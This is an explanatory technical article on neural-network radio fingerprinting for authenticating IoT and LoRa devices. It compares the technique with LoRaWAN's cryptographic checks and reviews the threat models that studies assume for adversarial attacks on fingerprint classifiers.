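# Neural radio fingerprinting for device authentication and its exposure to adversarial signals

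## How a neural network recognises a radio by its signal

Radio fingerprinting identifies a wireless transmitter from the small distortions that its hardware leaves in its signal. Two sensors of the same model sending the same bits produce slightly different waveforms, because no two oscillators or amplifiers are made exactly alike. The differences are too small to disturb communication, but a receiver can measure them and tell the sensors apart. Engineers have proposed using the technique to authenticate devices on the Internet of Things (IoT), such as cheap networked sensors, meters and trackers. Its main appeal is that the receiver does all the work, so the devices need no changes. Much of the research concerns LoRa, a low-power, long-range radio modulation common in such devices.

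Early systems relied on features that engineers picked by hand, such as an error in the transmitter's frequency or the shape of the burst as the transmitter switches on. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification for LoRa Using Spectrogram and CNN*, point out that this approach requires detailed knowledge of the radio protocol, and that the hardware's imperfections interact, which makes each one hard to measure alone. Deep learning, in which a neural network chooses the features, entered the field with LoRa devices in 2017. Robyns, Marin and colleagues (2017), in *Physical-Layer Fingerprinting of LoRa devices using Supervised and Zero-Shot Learning*, trained networks on the signals of 22 devices with three kinds of chipset. The networks distinguished chipsets from different vendors with 99 to 100% accuracy, and devices with identical chipsets with 59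 to 99% accuracy. Robyns and colleagues considered this a threat to privacy, since an eavesdropper might track a device even if a future protocol hid its address.

### What happens to the signal on the way

Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security*, describe the received signal y with one equation:

y = R(h * F(x)) + n

Here x is the ideal signal, the waveform that the radio standard prescribes for a given message. F is everything the transmitter's hardware does to that waveform, which is the source of the fingerprint. The channel, h, is how the signal changes between the two antennas. Radio waves bounce off walls and vehicles and arrive as several delayed, weakened copies. The asterisk denotes convolution, which adds those copies together. R is the distortion that the receiver's hardware adds, and n is random noise.

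Only F belongs to the device, but the receiver observes only y. *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the intrinsic fingerprint, at the transmitter, from the observed one, which also carries traces of the channel and the receiver. (Its version of the equation adds the noise before R, so the receiver distorts the noise as well.) If each device in a training set stood on its own shelf, a network could reach high accuracy by learning the channel from each shelf instead of F. The receiver's distortion does no harm as long as the same receiver records both the training signals and the later ones, but R changes with a new receiver.

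Several hardware impairments make up F. The best known is the carrier frequency offset. A transmitter loads its data onto a carrier wave generated by an oscillator, and a cheap oscillator misses its nominal frequency by some parts per million. An error of 10 parts per million is common in LoRa devices, according to Shen and colleagues, which is about 8.7 kHz at 868 MHz, a European LoRa frequency. The receiver's oscillator has its own error, so the receiver measures the difference between the two. Oscillators also jitter at random, which engineers call phase noise.

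I/Q imbalance arises one step later. Many transmitters build the signal from two components, in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q), which ought to have equal strength and stand exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. In a real mixer the gains g_I and g_Q differ a little, and the angle is off by some amount that depends on θ. The survey by Zhang and colleagues writes the result as

s = g_I · x_I · e^(jθ) + j · g_Q · x_Q · e^(−jθ)

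which reduces to the ideal x_I + j·x_Q when both gains are 1 and θ is 0. The power amplifier comes last. An ideal amplifier multiplies every amplitude by the same factor, whereas a real one flattens the strong parts of the signal and shifts their phase. Ahmed, Quoitin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Learning-Based LoRa Radio Frequency Fingerprinting Identification*, point out that designers often run amplifiers close to this limit on purpose, because the clean operating range wastes power.

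It is uncertain how well this textbook transmitter describes a LoRa chip. Ahmed and colleagues note that data sheets from Semtech, the company that owns LoRa, suggest a different design, in which a control loop produces the modulated signal directly instead of mixing separate I and Q components. If so, I/Q imbalance in the transmitter may contribute less to LoRa fingerprints than the models imply. A neural network can recognise radios without knowing which design is right, because it doesn't estimate each impairment separately, but its users then know less about what it has learned.

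### LoRa's chirps and preamble

LoRa transmits chirps, signals whose frequency climbs or falls steadily across the channel. For a basic up-chirp the frequency, relative to the middle of the channel, is

f(t) = −B/2 + (B/T)·t

where B is the bandwidth and T the duration of the chirp. The duration is T = 2^SF / B, and SF, the spreading factor, is a setting from 7 to 12 that fixes how many bits each chirp carries. With SF = 7 and a bandwidth of 125 kHz, a frequent choice in experiments, one chirp lasts about a millisecond. To encode data the transmitter starts the chirp partway up the channel and lets it wrap round to the bottom when it reaches the top.

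Every LoRa packet opens with a preamble, which the receiver uses to detect the packet and align itself. The preamble usually consists of eight plain up-chirps, then two chirps that form a synchronisation word, then two and a quarter down-chirps. The plain up-chirps are the same in every packet from every device.

The preamble is the same for all devices, so using it holds x constant in the equation, and no difference between two recordings can come from the message. *Towards Scalable and Channel-Robust Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification for LoRa* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a second reason for using the preamble alone. The rest of the packet contains identifying data such as the sender's address, and a network trained on it could learn to identify devices by their addresses. Such a network would do well in tests but add no security, because an impostor can copy an address.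 Robyns and colleagues had solved the same problem while using every chirp in the packet, by first shifting each one back to its plain form, which removed the data and kept the hardware's errors.

### From samples to a decision

In research, the receiver is usually a software-defined radio, which records the signal as I/Q samples. These are pairs of numbers that give the signal's amplitude and phase over time, and the radio often records a million pairs a second. The next step depends on how the system enrols its authorised devices.

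In the simplest design, enrolment and training are the same thing. Engineers collect labelled packets from each authorised device and train a classifier with one output per device, and when a device joins or leaves they train it again. The 60-device study by Shen and colleagues avoids the retraining. Its network does not name devices at all; it turns each packet into a list of 512 numbers, which serves as the fingerprint. During training the network receives packets in threes, an anchor A and a second packet P from one device and a packet N from another, and incurs the penalty

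max( D(A,P) − D(A,N) + α, 0 )

where D is the distance between two fingerprints and α a small margin. The penalty disappears once the other device's packet lies farther away than the matching one by at least the margin. After that a new device can join by sending 100 packets, whose fingerprints go into a database. Enrolment has to take place in a controlled setting, or a rogue device could enrol itself.

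Preprocessing removes what does not reliably identify the device. Software finds the start of the packet, cuts out the preamble and scales it to a standard power, since signal strength mostly reflects distance. It then usually cancels the carrier frequency offset, which is one of the most distinctive impairments but drifts with temperature. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy*, recorded twelve Bluetooth devices that warmed from about 30 to 56 °C within five minutes of switching on, and found that the offset followed the temperature closely. In the earlier experiment by Shen and colleagues, with 20 LoRa devices, cancelling the offset raised accuracy from 75.59% to 96.44%. The average offset stays fairly steady from day to day, so their system also stores it for each device and rules out any candidate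 whose stored value is too far from the measured one, which raised accuracy to 97.61%.

The form of the input signal matters as much. In the same experiment, raw I/Q samples gave 83.36%, and a Fourier transform, which lists the frequencies in the whole signal, gave 87.36%. The 96.44% came from a spectrogram, which divides the signal into short overlapping windows and computes the frequencies in each. This produces an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other, where a chirp appears as a slanting line.

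A spectrogram still contains the channel. To remove it, the 60-device study introduced the channel-independent spectrogram. Convolution in time becomes multiplication in frequency, so column m of the spectrogram is H_m · F(X_m), the channel's response times the distorted signal. Neighbouring columns lie only 128 microseconds apart, too short a time for the channel to change much, and dividing one by the other gives

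H_(m+1) · F(X_(m+1)) / ( H_m · F(X_m) ) ≈ F(X_(m+1)) / F(X_m)

The division cancels the channel and leaves much of the hardware's effect. It also removes part of the fingerprint, because any distortion that only scales each frequency by a fixed amount cancels along with the channel. The division is also sensitive to noise, which, unlike the channel, changes from one window to the next. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes two such spectrograms from each signal, one with short windows, which place events precisely in time, and one with longer windows, which separate frequencies better.

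The network itself is often a convolutional one, the type familiar from image recognition, which passes small filters over the picture. Ma and colleagues use a vision transformer instead, and Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and Interpretable RF Fingerprinting with Shapelet-Enhanced Large Language Models*, feed I/Q samples into a pre-trained language model with most of its parameters frozen. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score z for each of the K enrolled devices, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

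p_k = e^(z_k) / ( e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K) )

The system then names the device with the highest probability.

### Signals from devices that never enrolled

A closed-set classifier assigns every signal to a known device, so it cannot reject a signal from an unknown one. Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric (2020) explain in *Open Set Wireless Transmitter Authorization* that the classifier's boundaries divide the whole space among the known devices, so a signal from a new transmitter always falls in a known device's region.

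For example, a gateway might have four enrolled devices, A, B, C and D. A packet arrives from a fifth, unenrolled device, and the network's last layer produces the scores 1, 4, 0 and −1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 4.6%, 93.0%, 1.7% and 0.6%, so the gateway attributes the packet to B and accepts it.

Suppose the signal had resembled none of the four radios, and each score had been ten points lower (−9, −6, −10 and −11). The percentages would have been exactly the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 93% means that B is a much better match than A, C or D, but it does not measure whether B is a good match.

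One remedy is to reject any packet whose highest probability is too low. This catches some unknown devices, but Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026) stress in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* that networks can assign high probabilities to inputs unlike anything in their training data. They use an "energy" score, −log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)), which preserves the overall level of the scores. Higher values suggest an unfamiliar signal. The energy is about −4.1 for the first set of scores above and 5.9 for the second, so it would expose the second packet but might well miss the first if B's own packets produce similar scores.

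Researchers distinguish two tasks that go beyond closed-set classification. Anomaly detection determines only whether a signal comes from any authorised device, and treats them all as a single class. Open-set recognition also identifies which authorised device sent the signal, which a network needs if its devices have different privileges. The 60-device study does this by comparing a packet's fingerprint with the 15 nearest in the database and rejecting the packet if the average distance exceeds a threshold. Ma and colleagues pair a classifier with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress fingerprints and rebuild them. Because the autoencoder is trained only on authorised devices, it tends to rebuild other fingerprints badly, and the system rejects a signal if the error is large. Neither method needs examples from the attacker's hardware, which a defender is unlikely to have.

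Passing such a test shows at most that a packet came from some enrolled device. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), a study of ship transponders, notes in its review of earlier work that rejecting unknown signals does not guarantee that known ones are identified correctly. To catch an enrolled device that uses another's address, the network must also identify which device sent the packet.

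### False acceptance and false rejection

A threshold can cause false acceptance, which admits an unauthorised transmitter, or false rejection, which refuses an authorised one. In the framework of Zhang and colleagues, each device has an acceptance region, which must be wide enough for the normal variation in its own signals and narrow enough to exclude signals from other devices. Widening the region reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. A common summary measure is the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where the two rates are equal, which is 50% for random guessing.

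Ma and colleagues measured it with ten authorised and five rogue LoRa devices, adding artificial noise to recordings made one metre from the receiver.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Equal error rate across the five rogue devices |
|---|---|
| 40 dB (signal 10,000 times as strong as noise) | 0.2–3.1% |
| 30 dB (1,000 times) | 4.5–14.2% |
| 20 dB (100 times) | 16.9–39.0% |
| 10 dB (10 times) | 29.0–49.7% |

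At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the system did little better than guessing for some of the devices. This is a serious limitation for LoRa, whose main attraction is that a receiver can decode packets weaker than the noise, below 0 dB. A gateway may therefore decode a distant sensor's messages correctly but have almost no usable fingerprint for it.

The same system shows that closed-set accuracy is a poor guide to how well a system decides which devices to admit. On signals received at 20 to 30 dB without added noise, it identified authorised devices correctly 91.1% of the time. For detecting rogue devices, the study reports an "area under the curve" above 0.72. This is the probability that a random rogue packet is rated more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure averages over all possible thresholds, but a working gateway has to choose one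 and keep using it as its devices age and warm up. According to *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, most open-set studies report accuracy or the area under the curve and do not provide a threshold that still works after such drift.

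## Why fingerprints were proposed for IoT and LoRa devices

Radio fingerprinting may be useful despite its errors if the usual ways of checking a device's identity work badly on cheap hardware. Its proponents argue that they do, and their papers make much the same points about addresses, keys and computing requirements. Most of these points concern the Internet of Things in general. Some are weaker for LoRaWAN, the network protocol that runs over LoRa, because it has its own cryptographic authentication.

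### The proponents' case

Every networked device has an identifier, such as the media access control (MAC) address of a Wi-Fi card. Because the address is only a number in the packet, any transmitter can send it. Ma and colleagues give this as one reason to examine the signal instead, as do Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Silhouette Score Efficient Radio Frequency Fingerprint Feature Extraction*.

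Cryptography solves the problem of copied addresses, because a device can prove that it knows a secret key. Ma and colleagues concede that such methods provide "strong security guarantees", but object that secret keys are hard to share among all the legitimate devices of an IoT network. Zhang and colleagues add in their survey that the keys are hard to renew. With symmetric encryption, both sides hold the same key, so someone has to put it into the device beforehand and replace it later, when the device may be on a roof or under a street.

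Public-key cryptography needs no shared secret, since each device publishes one key and keeps a second one private. Zhang and colleagues object that its algorithms demand more computation and power than many IoT devices have, and that quantum computers may one day break it. Cherniavskyi (2026), in *Cross-layer IoT security using radio frequency fingerprinting and lightweight cryptography*, applies the energy argument to LoRa and similar networks. Datagram Transport Layer Security, a standard protocol for setting up encrypted connections, begins with a long exchange of messages that may have to be split over several packets, using up scarce bandwidth and battery power.

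Fingerprinting, by contrast, is passive and requires no protocol change or extra energy from the device. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider it particularly suitable for old and low-power equipment. Such equipment is common. In *LoRaWAN Smart Metering Reaches Scale as European Tenders Quadruple* (2026), the LoRa Alliance, the industry body that maintains LoRaWAN, put the number of LoRaWAN devices at 150 million, including more than 30 million meters.

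The last argument is that a fingerprint is hard to copy, though papers word this claim differently. Zhao and colleagues write "difficult to forge". He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels*, call the impairments "costly to mimic", while Yang and colleagues call fingerprints "unique, unforgeable, and stable". If a fingerprint is merely costly to mimic, an attacker with enough money could still forge it. Neither He's group nor Yang's tested the claim. He's group simulated twelve Wi-Fi transmitters to see whether identification survives a change of receiver, and Yang's measured how well the signals of different devices separate when the channel varies. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical framework includes unforgeability among four properties that a trustworthy fingerprint must have, and they write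 that the field still lacks a fundamental theory of why fingerprints can serve as reliable identities.

### How LoRaWAN authenticates a device

LoRaWAN uses symmetric encryption with AES-128, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys. The LoRa Alliance's *TS001-1.0.4 LoRaWAN® L2 1.0.4 Specification* (2020) defines two ways for a device to join a network.

In over-the-air activation, each device starts with an identifier and its own root key, the AppKey, and a join server holds a copy of the key. The device sends a join request with a code computed from the root key, and the network checks the code by repeating the computation, as the LoRa Alliance's *LoRaWAN Security* (2019) explains. If the network accepts the request, two session keys are derived from the root key, which itself never goes over the air. The network session key (NwkSKey) is used to check that packets are genuine, and the application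 session key (AppSKey) is used to encrypt the data.

Activation by personalisation skips this exchange. The manufacturer or operator stores the address and both session keys in the device, which can then transmit as soon as it has power. However, the device uses the same session keys for its whole life. The LoRa Alliance notes that "no rekeying is possible" and recommends over-the-air activation where security matters more.

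Once a device has joined, each of its packets ends with a four-byte message integrity code. *LoRaWAN® Specification v1.0.3*, an earlier edition, gives the calculation as

cmac = aes128_cmac(NwkSKey, B0 | msg)

MIC = cmac[0..3]

Here msg is the whole message, including its headers and the encrypted data. B0 is a short block that contains, among other things, the device's address and a frame counter that goes up with every packet. The vertical bar joins the two. aes128_cmac uses the network session key to compute a code from them, and the device transmits the first four bytes of that code. The network server has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the packet if the four bytes don't match.

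Anyone who alters the message without knowing the key has to guess the new code, with a 1 in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) chance of being right. Because the counter is part of the calculation, an attacker can't renumber an old packet to make it look new. The same method protects messages sent to a sensor, so the sensor can check that a command came from its own network.

### How well the arguments fit LoRaWAN

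The argument that devices need fingerprints because addresses can be copied mostly does not apply to LoRaWAN, since an attacker who copies an address but lacks the key cannot produce the right integrity code. The argument better suits networks that admit devices by address alone.

The argument that cryptography uses too many resources applies to public-key methods, but LoRaWAN devices already run AES, a symmetric cipher, on every packet. A fingerprint would save them energy only if the operator turned AES off. In Cherniavskyi's measurements on a server, encrypting a small message with Ascon, a lightweight symmetric cipher, took about 305 nanoseconds, while deriving a shared secret by public-key exchange took about 67 microseconds, some 220 times as long. On an Arduino Uno R4, a cheap 32-bit controller board, encrypting 16 bytes took about 1.2 milliseconds, which is negligible for a sensor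 that reports occasionally.

The same board carries out the public-key exchange, and all its software fits into 48 kilobytes of storage and about 6 kilobytes of working memory, so public-key cryptography can fit on fairly modest hardware. Cherniavskyi does not report how much energy the exchange uses, which we would need to know to judge whether it demands too much of small devices. Meanwhile, the symmetric alternative has improved. In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalised a standard based on Ascon for very small devices (Payne, 2025, *NIST finalises IoT cryptography standard*).

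Quantum computing is also a weak argument for fingerprinting LoRaWAN devices. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes it as a threat to public-key cryptography, which LoRaWAN's standard joining procedure does not use. The LoRa Alliance (2026) also plans an extension for 2027 that would let networks switch to any future set of ciphers.

Key management is a stronger argument. Session keys are easy to renew because a device gets new ones each time it rejoins the network, and Semtech's *Security Best Practices for the Join Procedure* advises operators to have devices rejoin occasionally. Rejoining doesn't replace the root key, though, which somebody still has to install and keep secret. In *LoRaWAN® Is Secure (but Implementation Matters)* (2020), the LoRa Alliance acknowledges that attackers can compromise networks whose operators store keys carelessly or use the same ones in several devices.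 In August, the LoRa Alliance (2026) announced specifications that automate part of the set-up by letting a network download a device's profile. But one profile covers a whole type of device, so it cannot supply the secret key that each device needs.

Fingerprinting does not remove this work, because a fingerprint cannot encrypt anything. An operator who wants to keep the network's readings private still needs keys. Fingerprinting also adds work, because the operator has to enrol each device's fingerprint in a controlled setting.

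The basic technique requires no change to old devices, but the receiver must supply I/Q samples to a neural network, whereas an ordinary gateway only has to pass on decoded packets. Cherniavskyi points out that deep neural networks far exceed the capacity of Arduino-class controllers, so a sensor of that kind could not use one to verify its gateway. Some remedies for channel effects also require the device to take part. In the method of Yang and colleagues, the device must invert a received signal in the frequency domain before transmitting it for authentication, so an old meter would need at least new software.

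An operator also cannot reissue a fingerprint. The operator can replace a stolen key, though for a personalised device this means reprogramming the device. But if somebody learns to imitate a radio's distortions, the operator has to replace the radio or stop trusting its fingerprint. Unlike a key, a fingerprint is not secret, because the device transmits it with every packet and anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can record it. Its security therefore depends entirely on how hard it is to reproduce.

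The two methods also differ greatly in how often they accept a rogue packet by chance. The chance of guessing an integrity code is one in 4.3 billion. In the best case that Ma and colleagues measured, the fingerprinting system accepted about one rogue packet in 500. The rogue devices were ordinary radios that were not imitating legitimate devices.

### Failures that a fingerprint might catch

An integrity code proves only that the sender knows the key. An attacker who has the key can compute valid codes on any hardware, so the odds of one in 4.3 billion no longer apply. This is the best argument for fingerprints. Cherniavskyi argues that once an attacker has extracted the keys from a captured device, cryptography alone cannot distinguish a clone from the original, so the network needs a check that does not depend on stored secrets.

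| What goes wrong | Integrity code | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies a device's address | Catches it | Might catch it |
| A thief puts a device's keys into another radio, or builds a full clone | Misses it | Might catch it |
| Somebody alters the content of a packet on its way to the network | Catches it | Cannot catch it from the preamble |
| The network server alters the data after checking the packet | Misses it | Misses it |
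| Malicious software takes over a genuine device | Misses it | Misses it |

A fingerprint computed from the preamble cannot authenticate the data that follows. The LoRa Alliance warns that a network server may be able to alter encrypted data even if it cannot read it, and recommends additional end-to-end protection for applications that need it. Neither fingerprints nor cryptographic keys can reveal that a device is controlled by malicious software, because the device still has the right keys and the right radio.

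How much the second row of the table matters depends on how easily thieves can obtain keys. According to the LoRa Alliance's *Security FAQ*, unique root keys prevent cloning as long as nobody can read them out of the device. Some manufacturers store them in secure elements, which are tamper-resistant chips. Since every device has its own key, extracting one compromises only that device. The frame counter may also give some warning, because an original and a clone that count separately will eventually send the server inconsistent numbers.

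These protections leave a gap for older equipment. A utility can't add a secure element to a meter it has already installed, and a thief who extracts the keys of a personalised device can keep using them until someone replaces or reprograms the device. A passive check would be most useful for devices like these, if it worked reliably.

### Sole authenticator, second factor or alarm

Researchers have proposed fingerprints for several uses, and the arguments above support some better than others. The most ambitious proposal is to make the fingerprint the sole authenticator. He and colleagues present the technique as a "non-cryptographic alternative" to conventional authentication. On a LoRaWAN network, this would replace a check that protects the content of every packet with one that does not. Cherniavskyi rejects fingerprints as an "isolated defense mechanism" because their results are probabilistic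 and change with the channel. Relying on fingerprints alone makes more sense for equipment that has no keys, such as the ship transponders mentioned earlier, whose standard broadcasts carry no cryptographic proof of identity.

When the fingerprint is used as a second factor, the network accepts a packet only if both the integrity code and the fingerprint match. A thief with a stolen key would then also need a radio that the network accepts as the original. However, the network also refuses some packets from genuine devices with valid keys.

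In the third role, the system accepts or rejects a packet based on the key alone, and a mismatched fingerprint triggers an alarm for the operator to investigate. The University of California's *Cross-Layer Device Fingerprinting System and Methods* describes such a system, which detects copied MAC addresses using a list of authenticated devices and their I/Q gain imbalance. It detected them with over 90% accuracy, but only in preliminary experiments on a software testbed. For LoRa, *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication* (Sagduyu and Erpek, 2024) treats distinguishing devices and flagging rogue signals as separate tasks, and an alarm for stolen keys may need both.

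Of the three, the alarm suits LoRaWAN best on present evidence. It leaves the existing protection intact and addresses the case that the keys cannot handle. A false alarm does not by itself make the network lose a reading.

### Designs that combine fingerprints with cryptography

Cherniavskyi built a prototype in which a fingerprint check comes before the cryptography. A device first asks the server for a cookie, a short piece of signed data, and then returns it together with a temporary public key. Before doing any public-key calculation, the server compares four measurements of the incoming signal with a stored profile of the device. These are the signal strength, the signal-to-noise ratio, the duration of the preamble and the frequency error. There is no neural network, only the squared distance

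D² = Σ (B_k − V_k)²

where B_k is the stored value of measurement k and V_k the new one. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the server drops the request. After each accepted exchange it moves the profile a little towards the new measurements, so that the profile can follow gradual changes.

If the request passes, both sides derive a shared secret and from it two keys. One is for Ascon, which encrypts the device's readings and ties each to a timestamp and a sequence number. The other is for TESLA, a protocol that authenticates commands from the server to many devices at once. TESLA's difficulty is that a device able to check a broadcast with a shared key could also forge one with it. The protocol gets round this by delaying the key:

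1. The server prepares a chain of keys in which each is the hash of the next, K_(t−1) = H(K_t). A hash is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so nobody can work out the next key from those already published.
2. In interval t the server sends a command with a code computed from K_t, which it has not yet revealed. The devices store the command.
3. In the following interval the server publishes K_t. Each device checks that its hash equals the previous key and then verifies the code.

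The devices stop accepting new commands under K_t when its interval ends, which happens before anyone else can use K_t. This requires the clocks to agree, so Cherniavskyi had to add synchronisation. The fingerprint is not used in this step because it checks only devices that request a connection.

The fingerprint check uses signal strength and signal-to-noise ratio, which depend largely on where a device stands, so a genuine sensor could fail after somebody moves it. The check also saves work only for the server, because the device has already generated and sent its temporary key. The server needed only 4.57 milliseconds on average for the whole exchange. To test the check, Cherniavskyi fed it measurements that deviated from the stored profiles, and it discarded those beyond the threshold. This confirms that the comparison works as programmed, but it doesn't show whether a second radio's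 measurements would differ enough from the first's to be rejected.

*Practical Cross-Layer Radio Frequency-Based Authentication Scheme for Internet of Things* combines a fingerprint with a challenge-response exchange, in which a device proves that it knows a secret by answering a fresh question. If the fingerprint fails, the scheme falls back on a cryptographic check, which gives a genuine device with a distorted signal another chance. But a thief who has the key can also pass the cryptographic check, so the network has to require both checks to stop that thief.

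Fingerprints play their most important role in a scheme for drones proposed by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *Securing Cross-Domain Internet of Drones*. Drones that move between regions have to enrol repeatedly with ground stations, and most protocols require a secure setting each time. In this scheme, the drone enrols by radio and its fingerprint authenticates it. After that, the drone uses a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose response to a given input depends on random variations in its manufacture, to generate keys when needed instead of storing them. Chen and colleagues contrast this with an earlier protocol that turned a radio fingerprint into a secret string for cryptographic use but still required devices to store other secrets, which a thief could extract from a crashed drone.

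Using the fingerprint only at enrolment leaves fewer chances for error, but makes each error more serious, because an impostor who passed would obtain valid credentials. The scheme also needs special hardware in every drone, so it loses the advantage fingerprinting has for old devices. Chen and colleagues checked the protocol with ProVerif, which searches a protocol's logic for flaws but cannot establish whether a receiver will mistake one radio for another. For that, they assume that fingerprinting is "intrinsically secure" against replay, because a retransmitted signal would show the wrong device's distortions.

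## Which attackers the studies assume

Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who only records a drone's signal and replays it. Other researchers give the attacker a copy of the neural network, an accomplice with a second receiver, or replies from the gateway. An attack's success rate means little without these assumptions, which security researchers call a threat model. Zhang and colleagues argue that any claim of unforgeability needs one. They distinguish attackers who replay recordings, those who use the same model of device as the victim, those who transmit from a software-defined radio, and those who adjust their signals to the receiver's responses.

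Many fingerprinting papers include no attacker. *To See or Not to See* (Feng and Sehatbakhsh, 2025) surveyed methods based on radio signals, network traffic and electromagnetic leakage, and found that few of the radio studies considered spoofing.

The attacks discussed here take place once the network is in use. Training-stage attacks are a separate threat, in which the attacker plants a hidden trigger in the network (a backdoor) or contaminates the training data. *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels* (2024) describes contamination by an attacker who sends packets under false identities during enrolment.

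### Three outcomes behind "attack success"

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, a separate study from the open-set one described earlier, define two goals. Let y be the device that really sent a packet, and ŷ′ the label that the network assigns after the attacker has added a perturbation. An untargeted attack aims for

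ŷ′ ≠ y

which any wrong label satisfies. A targeted attack aims for

ŷ′ = y_tar

where y_tar is one label chosen in advance. Both definitions stop at the label and leave open what the gateway does with it.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a gateway with enrolled devices A, B, C and D, an attacker transmits while B is sending, and the neural network labels B's packet as C's. If the gateway acts on the label alone, it files B's reading under C or grants B the privileges of C. If it compares the label with the address in the packet, it finds a mismatch and refuses B, and the operator loses a reading, much as with ordinary jamming. The gateway has not admitted an unauthorised device in either case. That would require it to accept a packet from a fifth, unenrolled radio. "Attack success" can therefore mean that a genuine device is mistaken for another, that a genuine device is refused,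 or that an outsider is admitted.

Ma and colleagues perturbed packets from enrolled devices, so their success rates measure how often the network mistakes one genuine device for another. They infer that a targeted attack would let an adversary pass as any enrolled device, including the most privileged. An outsider would have to send packets from a different radio, which would add its own distortions, and the experiment did not include such a radio.

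Their success rates also include packets that would have counted without an attack. The untargeted rate is the share of all test packets that receive a wrong label, including those that the network would have got wrong anyway, so a network with 92% accuracy starts at 8%. Ma and colleagues also test ordinary noise of the same power, which gives a fair baseline. The formula for targeted attacks counts every packet that receives the chosen label, including those that really came from the chosen device. With ten equally represented devices, those packets alone could contribute about 10%.

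In the LoRa study by Sagduyu and Erpek, a second classifier labels each signal as legitimate or rogue. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes either kind of error, so the single success rate combines legitimate signals labeled rogue with rogue signals labeled legitimate. For the targeted attack, Sagduyu and Erpek give the target label as "rogue" but describe the aim as getting rogue signals classified as legitimate.

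In *Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack*, Karunaratne, Krijestorac and Cabric (2020) use a classifier that decides only whether a transmitter is authorised. They count an attack as successful only when an unauthorised transmitter passes this fingerprint check.

A closed-set classifier assigns every signal to an enrolled device, so counting how often it admits an outsider is uninformative. A better measure is how often the outsider obtains one particular label, which random guessing among K devices achieves with probability 1/K. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) use this measure in *Replicating the Signature*, a study of Bluetooth devices. They add that their attacker could easily compromise the system if any enrolled identity would do, but against a closed-set classifier the same is true of an ordinary radio that makes no attempt at imitation.

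Some studies consider an attacker that is already enrolled and imitates another device. *Hacking the Waveform* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2020) calls this attacker "rogue", as distinct from "external", though most papers use "rogue" for a device that never enrolled. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* similarly distinguishes unknown ships from enrolled ones that broadcast another ship's identity number. An enrolled attacker already has access, but imitating another device may give it that device's privileges or cause its own messages to be attributed to the other device.

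Misclassification can also protect a transmitter's privacy, which Robyns and colleagues worried about. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) deals with transmitters that perturb their own signals so that an eavesdropper cannot recognise them.

### What the attacker knows about the network

To design a perturbation, an attacker usually needs a network to try it on. An attacker who cannot obtain the victim's network can train a surrogate model on signals from other devices that use the same protocol. The hope is that a perturbation that misleads the surrogate will also mislead the victim's network, a property called transferability. Ma and colleagues define four settings:

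- **White-box:** the attacker has the victim's network and its data.
- **Grey-box 1 (GB1):** the attacker knows the network but lacks the data, and uses a surrogate data set.
- **Grey-box 2 (GB2):** the attacker has the data but does not know the network's structure, and uses a surrogate model.
- **Black-box:** the attacker has neither, and needs surrogates for both.

The black-box setting is more demanding when the attacker's surrogate networks and data are less like the victim's. In Ma and colleagues' first black-box tests, the attacker had separate recordings of the victim's own ten devices, and the surrogate networks differed from the victim's by only one or two layers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may not even know the type of network, and their later tests used a different type and a second group of ten devices. The separation was still incomplete, because half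 of the attacker's devices were LoPy4 boards, the same model as all ten of the victim's.

Other papers use "black-box" for an attacker who knows more. Restuccia and colleagues' black-box attacker cannot look inside the network but sees its output for each signal sent, while Ma and colleagues' never queries the victim. Karunaratne and colleagues consider access to the network's detailed output unrealistic, so their attacker learns only whether each signal is accepted or refused, which an acknowledgement might reveal. Their attacker also knows the modulation and can stand close enough to the authorised transmitters that its channel varies in a similar way to theirs.

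Of the studies, *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) assumes the least knowledgeable attacker, who knows nothing about the network and has only standard radio equipment. This attacker either replays recorded signals or transmits Wi-Fi frames in the same format as the authorised devices, without trying to copy any device's hardware distortions.

### Access to the victim's receiver

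Albousayri and Hamdaoui consider the white-, grey- and black-box categories insufficient for radio, because they describe only access to the model. Someone attacking an image classifier can often work with the same picture file that the classifier receives. Two radio receivers, however, never record quite the same signal. In the notation used earlier, the victim V and the attacker A receive the same transmission as

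y_V = R_V(h_V * F(x)) + n_V

y_A = R_A(h_A * F(x)) + n_A

The attacker's and victim's recordings share only F(x), the signal as the target device distorted it, and differ in the channel h, the receiver's distortion R and the noise n. A surrogate trained on the attacker's recordings may therefore rely on features that are absent from the victim's recordings, even if it has the same design as the victim's network.

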